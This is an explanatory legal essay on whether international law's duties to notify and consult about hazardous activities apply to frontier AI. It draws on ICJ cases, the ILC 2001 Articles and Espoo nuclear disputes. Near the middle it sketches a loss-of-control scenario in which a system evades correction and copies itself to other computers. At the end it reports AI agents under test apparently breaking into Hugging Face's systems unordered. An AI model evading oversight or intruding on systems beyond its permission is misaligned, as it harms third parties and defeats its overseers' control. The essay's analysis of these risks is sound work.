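# Which states must be notified and consulted when the risk from frontier AI is global

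## What must a state tell other states before it allows a dangerous activity?

International law lets a state run or permit dangerous industries on its own soil, but limits that freedom when the danger crosses a border. The state must assess how large the danger to other countries is. If the danger exceeds a certain threshold, the state must also notify their governments before allowing the activity and consult them on how to make it safer. The duties to notify and consult are part of customary international law, rules that bind states even without a treaty because states follow them in practice and accept them as law.

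The state of origin is the state where someone plans or carries out the risky activity, or which has jurisdiction or control over it. An affected state, short for "state likely to be affected", is one that faces a risk of significant harm from the activity, in its own territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control. In the classic disputes, a map was enough to identify the affected state. Affected states are harder to identify for the development of a very capable AI system, if the worst harm the system could cause would reach every country.

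### The no-harm rule

Lawyers usually begin with the Trail Smelter arbitration. Sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and timber in Washington State, and Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the consequences are serious and the proof is clear.

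Eight years later the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, widened the idea in a case unrelated to pollution. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity" and said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, traces the duty to notify back to this case in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

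Albania had kept silent about a danger that was already in the water. The duty to tell a neighbour about a factory before licensing it is different, and it grew largely out of later environmental practice. At Stockholm in 1972 and again at Rio in 1992, states declared that they must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina's case against Uruguay over mills on the river between them, the ICJ stated the customary rule that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities in its territory that cause significant damage to the environment of another state. The Court returned to the rule in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) shows that the Court treats notification and consultation as elements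 of the due diligence that states owe when they try to prevent significant environmental harm.

Due diligence is a standard of conduct that requires a state to make its best efforts, not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The International Law Commission's draft commentary of June 2001 ties the required effort to the hazard. A state must take much more care with activities that rarely go wrong but do grave damage when they do. It must also keep up with technological change, so care that was adequate ten years ago may not be adequate today.

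### What the 2001 Articles are

For the details of the duty, lawyers turn to the Commission's draft articles of 2001 ("the 2001 Articles"). Pemmaraju (2023), the last of the three special rapporteurs who led the work, recounts its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission had been studying the responsibility of states for wrongful acts since 1955, but that project left out lawful activities that harm a neighbour despite due care. The standard examples were nuclear power and space flight. The Commission began separate work on such activities in 1978.

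Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, conceded that state practice varied so much that some lawyers saw no rule in it. He thought it consistently supported one duty, that a state where a danger arises must contain it for the sake of other states, if possible on terms agreed with them. A sentence in his outline said that other states had no right of action merely because the state of origin had skipped a procedural step. His successor, Julio Barbosa, deleted that sentence after objections inside and outside the Commission, but still allowed redress only where the failure led to harm.

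The International Law Commission's Articles on prevention of transboundary harm are not a treaty and do not bind states by their own force. The General Assembly "took note" of them in 2001, which is about the weakest response it can give to a text. In July 2015, the Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no UN instruments concluded on the basis of the drafts. The authority of each provision depends on how far it matches custom, which must be checked case by case because the preamble refers both to codifying the law and to developing it. The core duties to assess, notify and consult are well established, because the ICJ has stated them independently. The finer rules are less certain. Article 8, for instance, gives affected states up to six months to reply to a notice, but the Court's statements of custom include no such period. A government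 that went ahead after four months without an answer would depart from the Articles, but a claim that it had broken customary law would be much harder to win.

### Assess, notify, consult, decide

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), which settled two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, sets out the order most fully. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River without telling it, and Nicaragua complained about a road Costa Rica was building along the bank.

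Paragraph 104 sets out the steps. Before a state begins an activity that could harm the environment of another state, it must ascertain whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the potentially affected state and consult with it in good faith, where that is necessary to work out how to prevent or mitigate the risk. The International Law Commission takes "significant" to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial, and its definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm.

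Whether a state must notify others therefore depends on what its assessment finds. Nicaragua's own 2006 study predicted that the dredging would have no significant effect on the Colorado River, the branch that carries most of the water into Costa Rica, and experts for both sides later agreed. The Court concluded that there was no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to carry out an impact assessment and therefore no duty to notify or consult. Costa Rica plainly had an interest in the river, and a long dispute over it, but an interest alone does not entitle a state to notice.

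The Court reached a different result on Costa Rica's road, which was nearly 160 km long and ran beside the river for 108 km. About half of that riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, where hurricanes and steep slopes could wash sediment into the water. The Court found that this created a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica's counsel referred to a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one, and the studies Costa Rica did produce covered stretches already built. The Court held that an assessment must come before the project, so Costa Rica had breached its duty to carry one out.

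The Court did not examine whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because it had already found that Costa Rica made no proper assessment (paragraph 168). It seems better to read this as leaving the question open than as holding that a state has no duty to notify without an assessment. The second reading would reward governments that avoid assessing risk. The Court also required the initial judgment about risk to rest on an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances. The Commission likewise defines risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen, whatever the operator believed. Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to think it should have can ask the state of origin to apply the notification rule.

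*Pulp Mills* shows that a state can breach its duty to inform simply by giving notice too late. Uruguay broke a 1975 treaty with Argentina by issuing environmental authorisations for the mills before giving notice, although the Court did not find that the operating mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty. In *Silala* (2022), a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over a small shared watercourse, the Court confirmed that customary law requires a state on the watercourse to notify and consult the other about any planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm to it. The Court rejected Chile's claim that Bolivia had breached this duty, because Bolivia's modest works posed no such risk.

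Under article 8, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected of the risk and send them its assessment, along with the available technical information behind it. The International Law Commission intends this information to include the analysis the government used to reach its own view, as well as the raw figures. The state must also pass on data that become available later, but it need not commission new research for the other states. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration, which states adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development, contains looser versions of both duties. Notice must be "prior and timely" and consultation must start early and in good faith, but the principle sets no waiting period.

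Consultation under article 9 begins when any of the states concerned asks for it. They agree on a reasonable time frame at the outset and seek preventive measures that all of them can accept. They must consult in good faith. The Commission draws the meaning of this requirement from the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal held that consultations must be genuine and not mere formalities, and from the ICJ's view that talks are meaningless if one side insists on its position without contemplating any change.

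An affected state still cannot stop the project. If the talks fail, the state of origin may authorise the activity, provided it takes the affected state's interests into account. The Commission, drawing on *Lake Lanoux*, defends this rule on the ground that if no activity could proceed without agreement, a state could veto one by stalling the negotiations in bad faith. The affected state keeps its other rights, including the right to argue later that the activity was unlawful. This gives little protection to a country that fears catastrophe. The Commission wrote the Articles for lawful activities that normally benefit the host state's economy, and it did not want neighbours to be able to block them.

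### Frontier AI as a hazardous activity

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because they are general-purpose, one system can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Private companies build most of these systems. They train them in large data centres, then test and release them.

People who fear a catastrophe from such systems mainly have three routes in mind. A system good at finding and exploiting software flaws could help attackers shut down power grids, hospitals or payment networks in countries far from the developer. A system with expert knowledge of biology could help someone make and release a pathogen that spreads faster or kills more people than natural ones do. The third route is loss of control, in which the system pursues aims its developers did not intend and evades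 their attempts to correct it, perhaps by copying itself onto computers elsewhere, until nobody can reliably shut it down. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely these outcomes are, especially loss of control.

The Articles fit frontier AI imperfectly. They cover only harm that comes through an activity's physical consequences, a limit the Commission added to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. An epidemic clearly qualifies, a blackout after a cyberattack probably does, and a financial panic probably does not. The harm must also come from the nature of the activity and not from an intervening policy decision. The Commission's example is a weapons stockpile, where accidental explosion is a risk inherent in storage but use in war is not. By this analogy, loss of control fits best because it is a kind of accident. Misuse by outsiders fits less neatly, although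 a criminal's plan is not really a "policy decision", and a developer who releases a system to the public knows that strangers will use it.

Customary law also poses a difficulty, because the ICJ has framed the duties to assess and notify around environmental harm, and none of these routes to harm is mainly environmental. However, the Articles define harm to include harm to persons and property, and *Corfu Channel* concerned ships and sailors. Anyone who argues that custom already requires notice of AI dangers will have to rely on these two sources. A government that doesn't want to notify other states can reply that the Court's leading cases on notice of planned projects concern rivers.

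The duty stays with the state even when a company builds the system, because article 8 applies to activities that private entities plan as well as to the state's own. A private firm owned the smelter at Trail, but the tribunal still held that Canada had a duty to ensure that the smelter's conduct met Canada's obligations. The state need not run the tests itself. According to the International Law Commission, it must set up a regulatory framework and apply it, and article 6 obliges it to require prior authorisation for risky activities and for major changes to them, such as the large-scale use of new technology. If a government does not license AI development at all, there is no pending decision for the six-month pause to delay, and its first failure under the Articles is not requiring a licence.

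It is also not always clear which state must give notice. A company may have its headquarters in one country and train its system in another. The Commission treats territory as the main criterion, so the duty would seem to fall on the country with the data centre, even if the people who understand the system are elsewhere. Developing countries saw this problem during the drafting. After the Bhopal disaster, a gas leak at an Indian chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide, they objected to rules that would hold a host state accountable for risks it had no means of knowing about. Pemmaraju recounts that Barbosa first proposed to bind only a state that "knew or had means of knowing", and then proposed a presumption that the state did know, which did not meet their concerns.

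All of these duties assume that the state of origin knows which states to notify. Only affected states receive the notice, only they and the state of origin can call for consultations, and the state of origin must weigh their interests if the talks fail. The International Law Commission foresaw that a state might be unable, despite all its diligence, to identify every affected state before it authorises the activity. In that case, it must notify the others as soon as it learns of them and has had a reasonable time to work out who they are. That rule works when one more downstream neighbour on a river is identified late. But a government may honestly assess an AI system whose failure could begin in any computer network, or at any airport, and still not know which states to notify. Until it does, it cannot send the notice or start the six-month period.

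## How are affected states identified for rivers, factories and nuclear plants?

For most dangerous activities, a government can work out which states to notify by identifying the source of potential harm, tracing the route the harm would take, and checking whose territory lies on that route. Polluted water runs downstream, smoke drifts downwind, and fallout from a reactor accident settles where the weather carries it.

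The International Law Commission had harm of this kind in mind when it wrote the 2001 Articles. It requires the physical link between an activity and its effects abroad to operate "in response to a natural law". The Commission also thought that better science had strengthened the duty of prevention. Experts can now trace how a plant causes damage, which gives operators more reason to prevent it.

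Barboza, the Commission's second rapporteur on the subject, expected the tracing to be fairly easy. His *Fifth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1989) proposed to count any risk that a "simple examination" could identify, meaning a look at the activity and the substances involved in relation to the place, the surroundings and the way people use them. The final text omits the phrase, but the Commission's commentary still offers practical clues, including a plant's energy source, location, closeness to a border, and use of substances that treaties already list as hazardous.

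In each of the well-known factory cases, pollution spread by a single route. At Trail, smoke travelled through the air, and the tribunal knew its path well from what it called "probably the most thorough" study yet of an area polluted by industrial smoke. In 1986, chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, leading to a dispute between Germany and Switzerland. The Swiss government accepted that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

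Tracing works only if there is one source to start from, as Austria's delegate told the General Assembly's legal committee in 1988, in a statement that Barboza reproduced. A hazardous plant is a single, identifiable source, but car exhausts and domestic heating harm other countries through their accumulated emissions, and nobody can trace the damage back to one car or chimney.

### The Espoo Convention

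The most detailed rules on whom to notify are European. States adopted the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, and it took effect in 1997. It is the world's most comprehensive treaty on notice and consultation about major projects, according to *The right to have your voice heard*, a brochure from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the treaty's secretariat. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's entry on the convention lists 45 parties, including the European Union.

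*The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants* (2022), published by Italy's Practice, a website on how Italy applies international law, sets out the Convention's main steps. An appendix lists activities such as nuclear reactors. Before a party approves a listed activity that is "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact", it must assess the effects, notify and consult the parties likely to be affected, and let their public take part on terms equivalent to those for its own public. So the state of origin makes the initial decision about which parties are likely to be affected. A party that thinks it should have been notified can insist on discussions under article 3(7). If the two states cannot agree on whether harm is likely, they can put the question to a commission of experts. By 2022 only one such commission had sat, on a canal at the border between Romania and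 Ukraine.

The International Law Commission considered attaching a similar list to its own Articles but decided against it, because new technology would soon have made the list out of date and the danger of most activities depends on how and where people carry them out. A list also leads to arguments about what falls outside it, and UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) describes one. In April 2023 Belarus complained about a barrier that Poland had built through the Białowieża Forest on their shared border. Poland answered that the Convention did not cover a border wall and that, in any case, its national security laws could take precedence.

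The Implementation Committee reviews whether parties comply with the Convention. Its members come from the parties' governments, and the Meeting of the Parties decides whether to adopt its findings. The Committee has left states of origin very little of the room for judgment that the treaty's word "likely" seems to allow. In its view, "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". It bases this on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious damage.

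### A river: the Svydovets resort

In 2018 a developer gave notice of a tourism complex in the Svydovets mountains of western Ukraine, 78 km from the nearest border. The Committee took up the case on its own initiative. It conceded that effects abroad were not self-evident at that distance, but by its 2023 session it had reasons to think the complex might significantly affect Hungary and Romania, because the project was large and the River Tisza connects the area with their borders.

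The Committee closed the case because nobody had prepared an assessment or issued permits, and there was no sign that the developer would build. It told Ukraine that, if the project went ahead, Ukraine should assess whether the Convention applied.

Because the site's sewage would travel by river, the list of affected states is short. A country in another river basin could be closer to the site and still be unaffected. The Tisza flows on from Hungary into Serbia, but the Committee wrote only to Ukraine, Hungary and Romania. Other rivers join the Tisza along the way and dilute the site's releases, so at some point downstream the harm stops being significant.

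### Fallout: Hinkley Point C

A reactor's location is known in advance, but the path of any fallout is harder to predict because it depends on the wind at the time of the accident. Modellers assume a release of a certain size and composition, called the source term, run it through past weather records and map where the material would settle. The result depends heavily on the accident they assume. Fallout may be trivial outside the immediate area if the reactor's containment holds, but the harm can reach very far if it fails. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Britain restricted the sale of sheep from farms in Wales, more than 2,000 km away.

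A government can therefore shorten its list of affected states by assuming a milder accident. This is why Joint Project, a network of campaign groups, demands in *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026) that France publish calculations for the largest release whose probability is not zero, with maps of its spread across all of Europe.

The same disagreement lay behind the dispute over Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant on the Bristol Channel. The British government concluded that the plant was not likely to have a significant effect on any other country's environment, so it did not notify the countries that fallout might reach. Energy Voice, a trade publication, put the site 150 miles (about 240 km) from the Irish coast and reported that the Implementation Committee had found a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". The Committee thought Britain should have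 notified the countries an accident could affect, however unlikely the accident was. It later found that Britain had failed in its duty to examine what an accident could do abroad.

A committee under a related treaty, the Aarhus Convention on public participation, took a similar view of the same plant. According to the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the committee said that authorities must consider how large the effects of an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small".

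The Espoo Committee recommended that Britain ask the countries that might be affected, including those that "cannot exclude" a significant impact, whether notice would still be useful. BloombergNEF reported that the Committee also asked Britain to suspend work on the nuclear site until this was settled. SimplySwitch, a price-comparison service that quoted the recommendation to consult, named Norway, Iceland, the Netherlands and Austria as countries that had warned of fallout.

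Britain made some concessions without accepting that it had broken the Convention. The minister, Andrea Leadsom, told Parliament in May 2016 that the recommendations still needed the approval of the Meeting of the Parties, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hinkley Point C Power Station* (2016). In December her successors wrote to Ireland, repeating that Britain had no duty to consult but asking whether notice would be useful (Oireachtas, 2018). The parties met in Minsk in June 2017 and did not endorse the recommendations. A month later the UK government (2017) pointed this out in a letter to Germany but still offered to share updated environmental information. The draft decision that failed at Minsk covered other matters too, so the parties did not clearly reject the findings on Hinkley.

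British practice still changed. In a general notification for a later nuclear plant, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles applications for large projects in England, wrote that it was "mindful of the findings" in the Hinkley case. It notified Ireland of plans for Sizewell C in July 2020, and Ireland held a nationwide consultation, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application*. Sizewell, on England's east coast, is further from Ireland than Hinkley.

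### Old reactors and the 2020 guidance

Many European reactors are reaching 40 years of age, which raises the question of whether neighbouring states are entitled to notice when an existing plant keeps running. In December 2020 the parties to the Espoo Convention adopted guidance on extending the life of nuclear plants. According to the Council of the EU, the guidance took several years to prepare and was the most sensitive item on the agenda.

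The guidance is not binding. Italy's Practice reports that the guidance treats the scale of the modifications, the investment they need and the length of the extension as signs that a government is approving a new activity or a major change to an old one. Under the guidance, a government judging whether harm abroad is likely must consider how severe an accident would be, even if its probability is very low. None of the reported criteria is based on distance. Applying the guidance in March 2022, the Committee said that if accidents happened at nuclear plants, the likelihood of significant effects abroad could be "very high". This changes the Convention's test, because "likely" now describes what would follow from an accident, and the probability of the accident itself hardly matters.

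The list of states treated as affected by the Dutch nuclear plant at Borssele has grown, though the plant has not moved. When the Netherlands prepared to extend the plant's design life in 2012, it notified the neighbouring Belgian region of Flanders and some municipalities, but not the national authorities of Belgium or Germany. For its plan to run the plant beyond 2033, it consulted ten potentially affected parties. The Committee closed the case over the earlier extension and, as UNECE records, welcomed the wide notification.

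France resisted for longer, telling the Committee that its law had no concept of a reactor's design life and that the changes to its oldest reactors had no effects abroad. The Committee thought the wording of French law was irrelevant. France's own regulator had said that the designers assumed 40 years of service and that running the reactors for longer required new studies or equipment. The work cost an average of €235 million per reactor. In 2023 the Committee opened a formal case over the first reactor at Tricastin, in southern France.

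In November 2025 the Committee found France in breach of the Convention, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The Meeting of the Parties is due to decide in December 2026 whether to confirm this. France has already changed its practice for other reactors. It did notify other states of the safety review for two more reactors at the site, and Environment Agency Austria assessed those reactors in *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026), although Austria does not border France.

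### Finding a risk or ruling one out

Under the ICJ's rule, a state owes notice only after its assessment has confirmed a risk. The Committee's rule reverses that burden. The two rules give the same answer in easy cases. For example, the experts on Nicaragua's dredging had in effect excluded significant harm to the Colorado River, so even the Committee's rule would probably not have required notice on that ground.

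The rules give different results when the evidence is incomplete. An honest assessment of a reactor includes a small probability of a severe accident, and no one can know in advance which way the wind would carry the fallout. Under the ICJ's rule, the government can argue that it need not notify a country 1,000 km away because it has not confirmed a risk of significant harm there. Under the Committee's rule, it must notify that country unless it can show that fallout would not do significant harm there.

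The 2001 Articles fall between the two. They count an improbable disaster as a risk, but the International Law Commission excluded cases with only a very low probability of significant harm short of disaster. It wanted a threshold high enough that the duties would not apply to "virtually any activity".

The Committee's rule may carry little weight outside the treaty. The British reading of "likely" was closer to the ordinary meaning of the word than the Committee's. Britain, the Netherlands and France have since notified more widely, perhaps because they accept the Committee's view, or only because sending notice is easier than arguing about it. But all three are parties to the Convention, and what states do to comply with a treaty is weak evidence of a customary rule that binds everyone else. Neither the United States nor China, where companies train most of the leading AI systems, is a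 party.

### States left off the list

Under the commentary to article 8, a government that searches carefully but still misses an affected state may notify that state late. The International Law Commission wrote this rule for states that had searched diligently, so a government that never looked cannot rely on it. The duty to identify risks also continues after authorisation. The Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous because of an earthquake. Countries downstream would be entitled to notice after the earthquake, even though they were not when the reservoir was filled.

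Notice is much less useful once a government has authorised the activity, because the six-month pause can no longer delay that decision. A state that was not notified in time can still ask for consultations, which may take place while the activity is under way, but by then the operator has built the plant.

A state that was left out can request notice under article 11, but it must attach a documented explanation of its grounds. If the state of origin still thinks that it owes no notice, it must reply within a reasonable time and document its reasons. The requesting state can insist on consultations if the reply does not satisfy it. During the consultations, it can ask the state of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

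The Espoo Committee requires less of a state that identifies itself as affected. Italy's Practice reports the Committee's view that a party need only consider that a significant impact "could not be excluded" and say it wants to be notified. The state of origin must then apply the Convention.

Italy made only a half-hearted attempt to be consulted. It has no working reactors, but some of the oldest French ones are close to its border. In January 2021 its environment ministry asked France why it had consulted only the French public, and requested a cross-border consultation. Greenpeace Italia complained in April that France had not replied. When the Committee asked Italy whether it expected significant harm, Italy seems not to have answered either, at least by 2022. Even so, in 2023 the Committee found no sign that France had responded to Italy's letter and treated this as part of the suspected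 breach.

Some governments now ask other states directly whether they are likely to be affected. In May 2026 the Finnish Environment Institute (2026) put this question to each country it notified of a planned decree on nuclear facilities under a protocol to the Espoo Convention.

### Why the method breaks down for software

The part of the method that identifies the source works well for frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable systems, so the source is much easier to name than the millions of cars and chimneys in Austria's example.

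The location of a data centre, however, is a poor guide to who is in danger from the AI system trained there. The system is a file, which the company, or a thief who obtains it, can copy to servers on other continents. If the company publishes the file, anyone with enough computing power can run it. An inspector who examined the substances and surroundings of the data centre, as Barboza proposed, would find little that threatened the neighbours, except perhaps a strain on the electricity supply. The Espoo list includes large thermal power stations, so a gas plant built to run a data centre might require notice to a country downwind because of its fumes, but the list has no entry for the AI system.

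The route that harm from an AI system would take is also unknown. Nobody can predict the weather on the day of a reactor accident, but modellers have decades of records and know how particles behave in air. An attacker who uses an AI system to break into computers chooses the route according to where defences are weak, and can change it within hours. If a system escaped its developers' control, the route would depend on what the system did. A pathogen would spread by natural processes, and epidemiologists can model how it would follow air traffic from a given city. But they would still need to know the city, and they could not work that out from the location of the data centre.

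Finally, fallout and river pollution weaken as they spread, so a government can draw a line and say that the countries beyond it are safe. A copied program works equally well anywhere in the world. The harm it does may differ greatly between countries, but that depends on things like the state of their computer networks and hospitals, and little on distance. The harm from carbon dioxide doesn't depend on distance from the source either, which is why Micronesia, in the Pacific, could ask for a say over a Czech coal plant.

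The two correctives in the 2001 Articles face problems for the same reasons. The rule on states discovered late to be at risk helps if they are discovered before the harm occurs. With an AI system, the first sign that a particular country was at risk might be an attack, and by then the state of origin would owe it an emergency warning.

Article 11 looks more promising because it doesn't depend on a map, but the requesting state has to document its grounds. Italy could point to the reactors' age, their distance from the border and a safety review that France had put out for public consultation. A government worried about an AI system still in development may have only press reports and whatever the company has published about its tests. It could add evidence of how much its hospitals and power grid depend on vulnerable software, but almost every other government could make much the same request.

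## Does a global catastrophic risk make every state an affected state?

If almost every government could make the same request for notice under article 11, perhaps almost every government is entitled to notice. The International Law Commission wrote the 2001 Articles with rivers and smelters in mind, but their definitions support this conclusion well.

### What the definitions allow

Under article 2(c), harm in any foreign country counts as transboundary, even if that country is not a neighbour. Harm to a state's ships and platforms on the high seas also counts. The International Law Commission admitted that it could not forecast every form transboundary harm might take.

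Article 2(e) defines the affected state as "the State or States" where there is a risk of significant harm. The commentary confirms that one activity may have several affected states, and neither the article nor the commentary sets a maximum.

A state can be a "State likely to be affected" by an AI catastrophe even if the catastrophe is improbable, as many people who worry about one think it is. The Commission defines the term to mean a state in whose territory there is a risk of significant harm, and under article 2(a) such a risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

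If developing a frontier AI system carries a small chance of a disaster that would reach people in every country, every state faces a low probability of disastrous harm in its territory. By this argument, every state except the state of origin is an affected state, and article 8 entitles it to notice. The United Nations has 193 members, so the state of origin would have to notify at least 192 governments.

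This argument treats a global catastrophe as harm to each state separately, not as harm to humanity or the planet as a single victim. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, a report for a learned society of international lawyers called the Institut de Droit international, point out that the 2001 Articles leave out harm to the high seas and other areas outside every state's jurisdiction. An oil spill that polluted a stretch of mid-ocean water, without touching a coast or a ship, would therefore have no affected state. But nearly all the people killed and power grids damaged in an AI catastrophe would be in some state's territory. A global catastrophe would harm nearly 200 states at once, and article 2(e) applies to each of them separately.

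Applying the definition country by country also limits the argument. If an AI-designed pathogen would probably kill a million people on one continent and very few elsewhere, the states elsewhere could not use the size of the disaster abroad to show that they are affected. They would face a low probability of much smaller harm, and the Commission excluded such cases when the probability is very low. The claim that every state is affected therefore holds only if the harm would be disastrous, or at least serious, nearly everywhere.

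### Fifty expected deaths

The Commission put no numbers on "low" or "disastrous". It wrote that the threshold depends on the "combined effect" of an accident's probability and the damage it would do, an idea it took from a 1990 European code of conduct on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes.

The simplest way to combine probability and damage is to multiply them. If an AI system developed abroad has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 10% of a country's 5 million people, the expected toll there is 500,000 × 1/10,000, or 50 deaths. A chemical plant just across the border with a 1 in 10 chance of an explosion that would kill 500 people in the same country has the same expected toll. The country would clearly be entitled to notice of the plant. If the combined effect is what matters, it seems entitled to notice of the AI system too.

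| Chance of the event | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 500,000 | 0.005 |

These figures are invented and show only how the test behaves. Somewhere in the lower rows the risk becomes too small to count, but the Commission did not say where. It said that deciding what is significant is more a factual question than a legal one, and that it also involves values, which change with the circumstances and the period.

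The words "combined effect" allow reasonable ways of combining probability and harm besides multiplying them. A country that lost a tenth of its people would also lose many of the nurses, electricians and officials it needed to recover, so 500,000 deaths may be more than a thousand times worse than 500. A government that thought so would give extra weight to disasters. Another government might discount a probability that rests mostly on guesswork.

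The number of deaths in one country cannot exceed its population. For a country of 5 million, even a system that might kill everyone produces less than one expected death if the chance is below 1 in 5 million. This limit reduces a problem that makes some people distrust expected-harm calculations, which is that even a tiny probability produces a big number if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

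Counting expected deaths treats very small states badly. If the same catastrophe killed a tenth of a country of 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1. That country might drop off the list while a country of 5 million stayed on it, although losing a tenth of the population would devastate both equally. It makes more sense to measure the harm relative to each country's population.

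### Every state or none

If harm is measured this way and every country faces the same chance of the same proportional loss, the test must give the same result for all of them. Nuclear fallout, by contrast, thins out with distance, so the list of affected states grows one country at a time as modellers assume a worse accident. With uniform exposure, a small increase in risk that takes it over the threshold raises the number of required notices from none to 192.

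States are never equally exposed, so some would cross the threshold before others. But for a fast-spreading pathogen, or an AI system that nobody could shut down, the differences between countries may be small compared with the uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe, which can span a factor of a thousand or more. Which states count as affected would then depend almost entirely on the estimate of that probability. The state of origin makes the estimate, probably with figures from the company. If its government wants to avoid consulting 192 others, it has a strong reason to believe a low estimate, such as 1 in 100 million.

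A government can also make the risk look smaller by assessing each AI system separately. A hundred systems that each have a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000, but each may fall below the threshold on its own. The definitions in article 2 include no rule for adding such risks together. It seems more natural to treat a company's whole development programme as the activity, just as a regulator would assess a chemical plant and not each batch of chemicals it produces.

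There is no agreed estimate of how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a paper on compensation for cross-border AI harm, describes the likelihood, causes and timing of catastrophic harm as contested. Tran also calls AI risk a case of "Knightian uncertainty", an economics term for situations in which nobody can work out the odds. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That answer covers all AI over many decades, so it is of little use to a government assessing one company's next system.

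Still, uncertainty doesn't clearly help a government that wants to send no notices. Suppose that credible estimates for a system ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. In the country of 5 million, expected deaths would range from 5,000 to 5, and even 5 is probably high enough to count. To justify sending no notice, the government would have to defend an estimate far below that range, such as 1 in 100 million, and it can hardly be confident in such a figure if nobody can work out the odds.

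### Software, strangers and physical consequences

The Articles cover only physical consequences, so only part of the total probability counts. Under the commentary to article 1, the activity must also have "a physical quality" from which the harm flows.

Software fits this badly because people fear an AI system for what it can do, wherever someone runs it, whereas a chemical plant is dangerous because of the substances it holds.

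One answer is that computers run programs by physical processes, so a cyberattack that opens the gates of a dam is a physical chain of events from start to finish. This argument is too broad, because bank transfers also run on physical processes, and the International Law Commission plainly meant to exclude harm from monetary policy.

The International Law Commission limited article 1 to physical consequences in order to leave out economic policy and keep the subject manageable, and training an AI system is not a policy of that kind. A flooded valley is also clearly a physical consequence. In a footnote about impact assessment, the Commission cited a 1927 treaty against radio stations that interfere with other countries' signals and a 1936 treaty against broadcasts that incite people in another state. A footnote about other treaties is only weak evidence of what article 1 covers, but it suggests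 that the Commission did not think harm had to travel as a substance.

Misuse by outsiders is a harder case. If a criminal uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills people, a human decision comes between the system's training and the deaths. A government could cite the Commission's example of the weapons stockpile and argue that developing an AI system does not in itself lead to its use in a crime.

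However, a crime is not a "policy decision" like going to war, and the Commission's account of due diligence draws on a dispute in which other people's choices caused all the harm. The United States claimed that Britain should have prevented the departure of the *Alabama*, a warship built in England for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. It argued that due diligence required a neutral country to stop "designing men" from using its soil for acts of war. The Commission noted that the tribunal seemed to prefer this definition to Britain's narrower one. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ also held Albania responsible without finding that Albania had laid the mines.

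Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* takes a similar view of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. It argues that states probably have a duty to try to prevent agents developed or deployed in their territory from causing harm abroad, whether through malfunction or misuse.

These authorities concern how much care a state must take, and the *Alabama* dispute rested on the special law of neutrality, so they do not settle which activities the Articles cover. But a laboratory holding a deadly virus seems to pose a risk of its own, even if a thief would have to steal the virus first. Most regulators would treat poor locks as part of the laboratory's hazard, and an AI system that strangers can use or steal seems much the same.

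Loss of control does not raise this problem, because the harm does not depend on an outsider's decision. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents the company was testing had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the incident suggests that an AI system can cause harm outside its developer's premises without anyone having ordered it.

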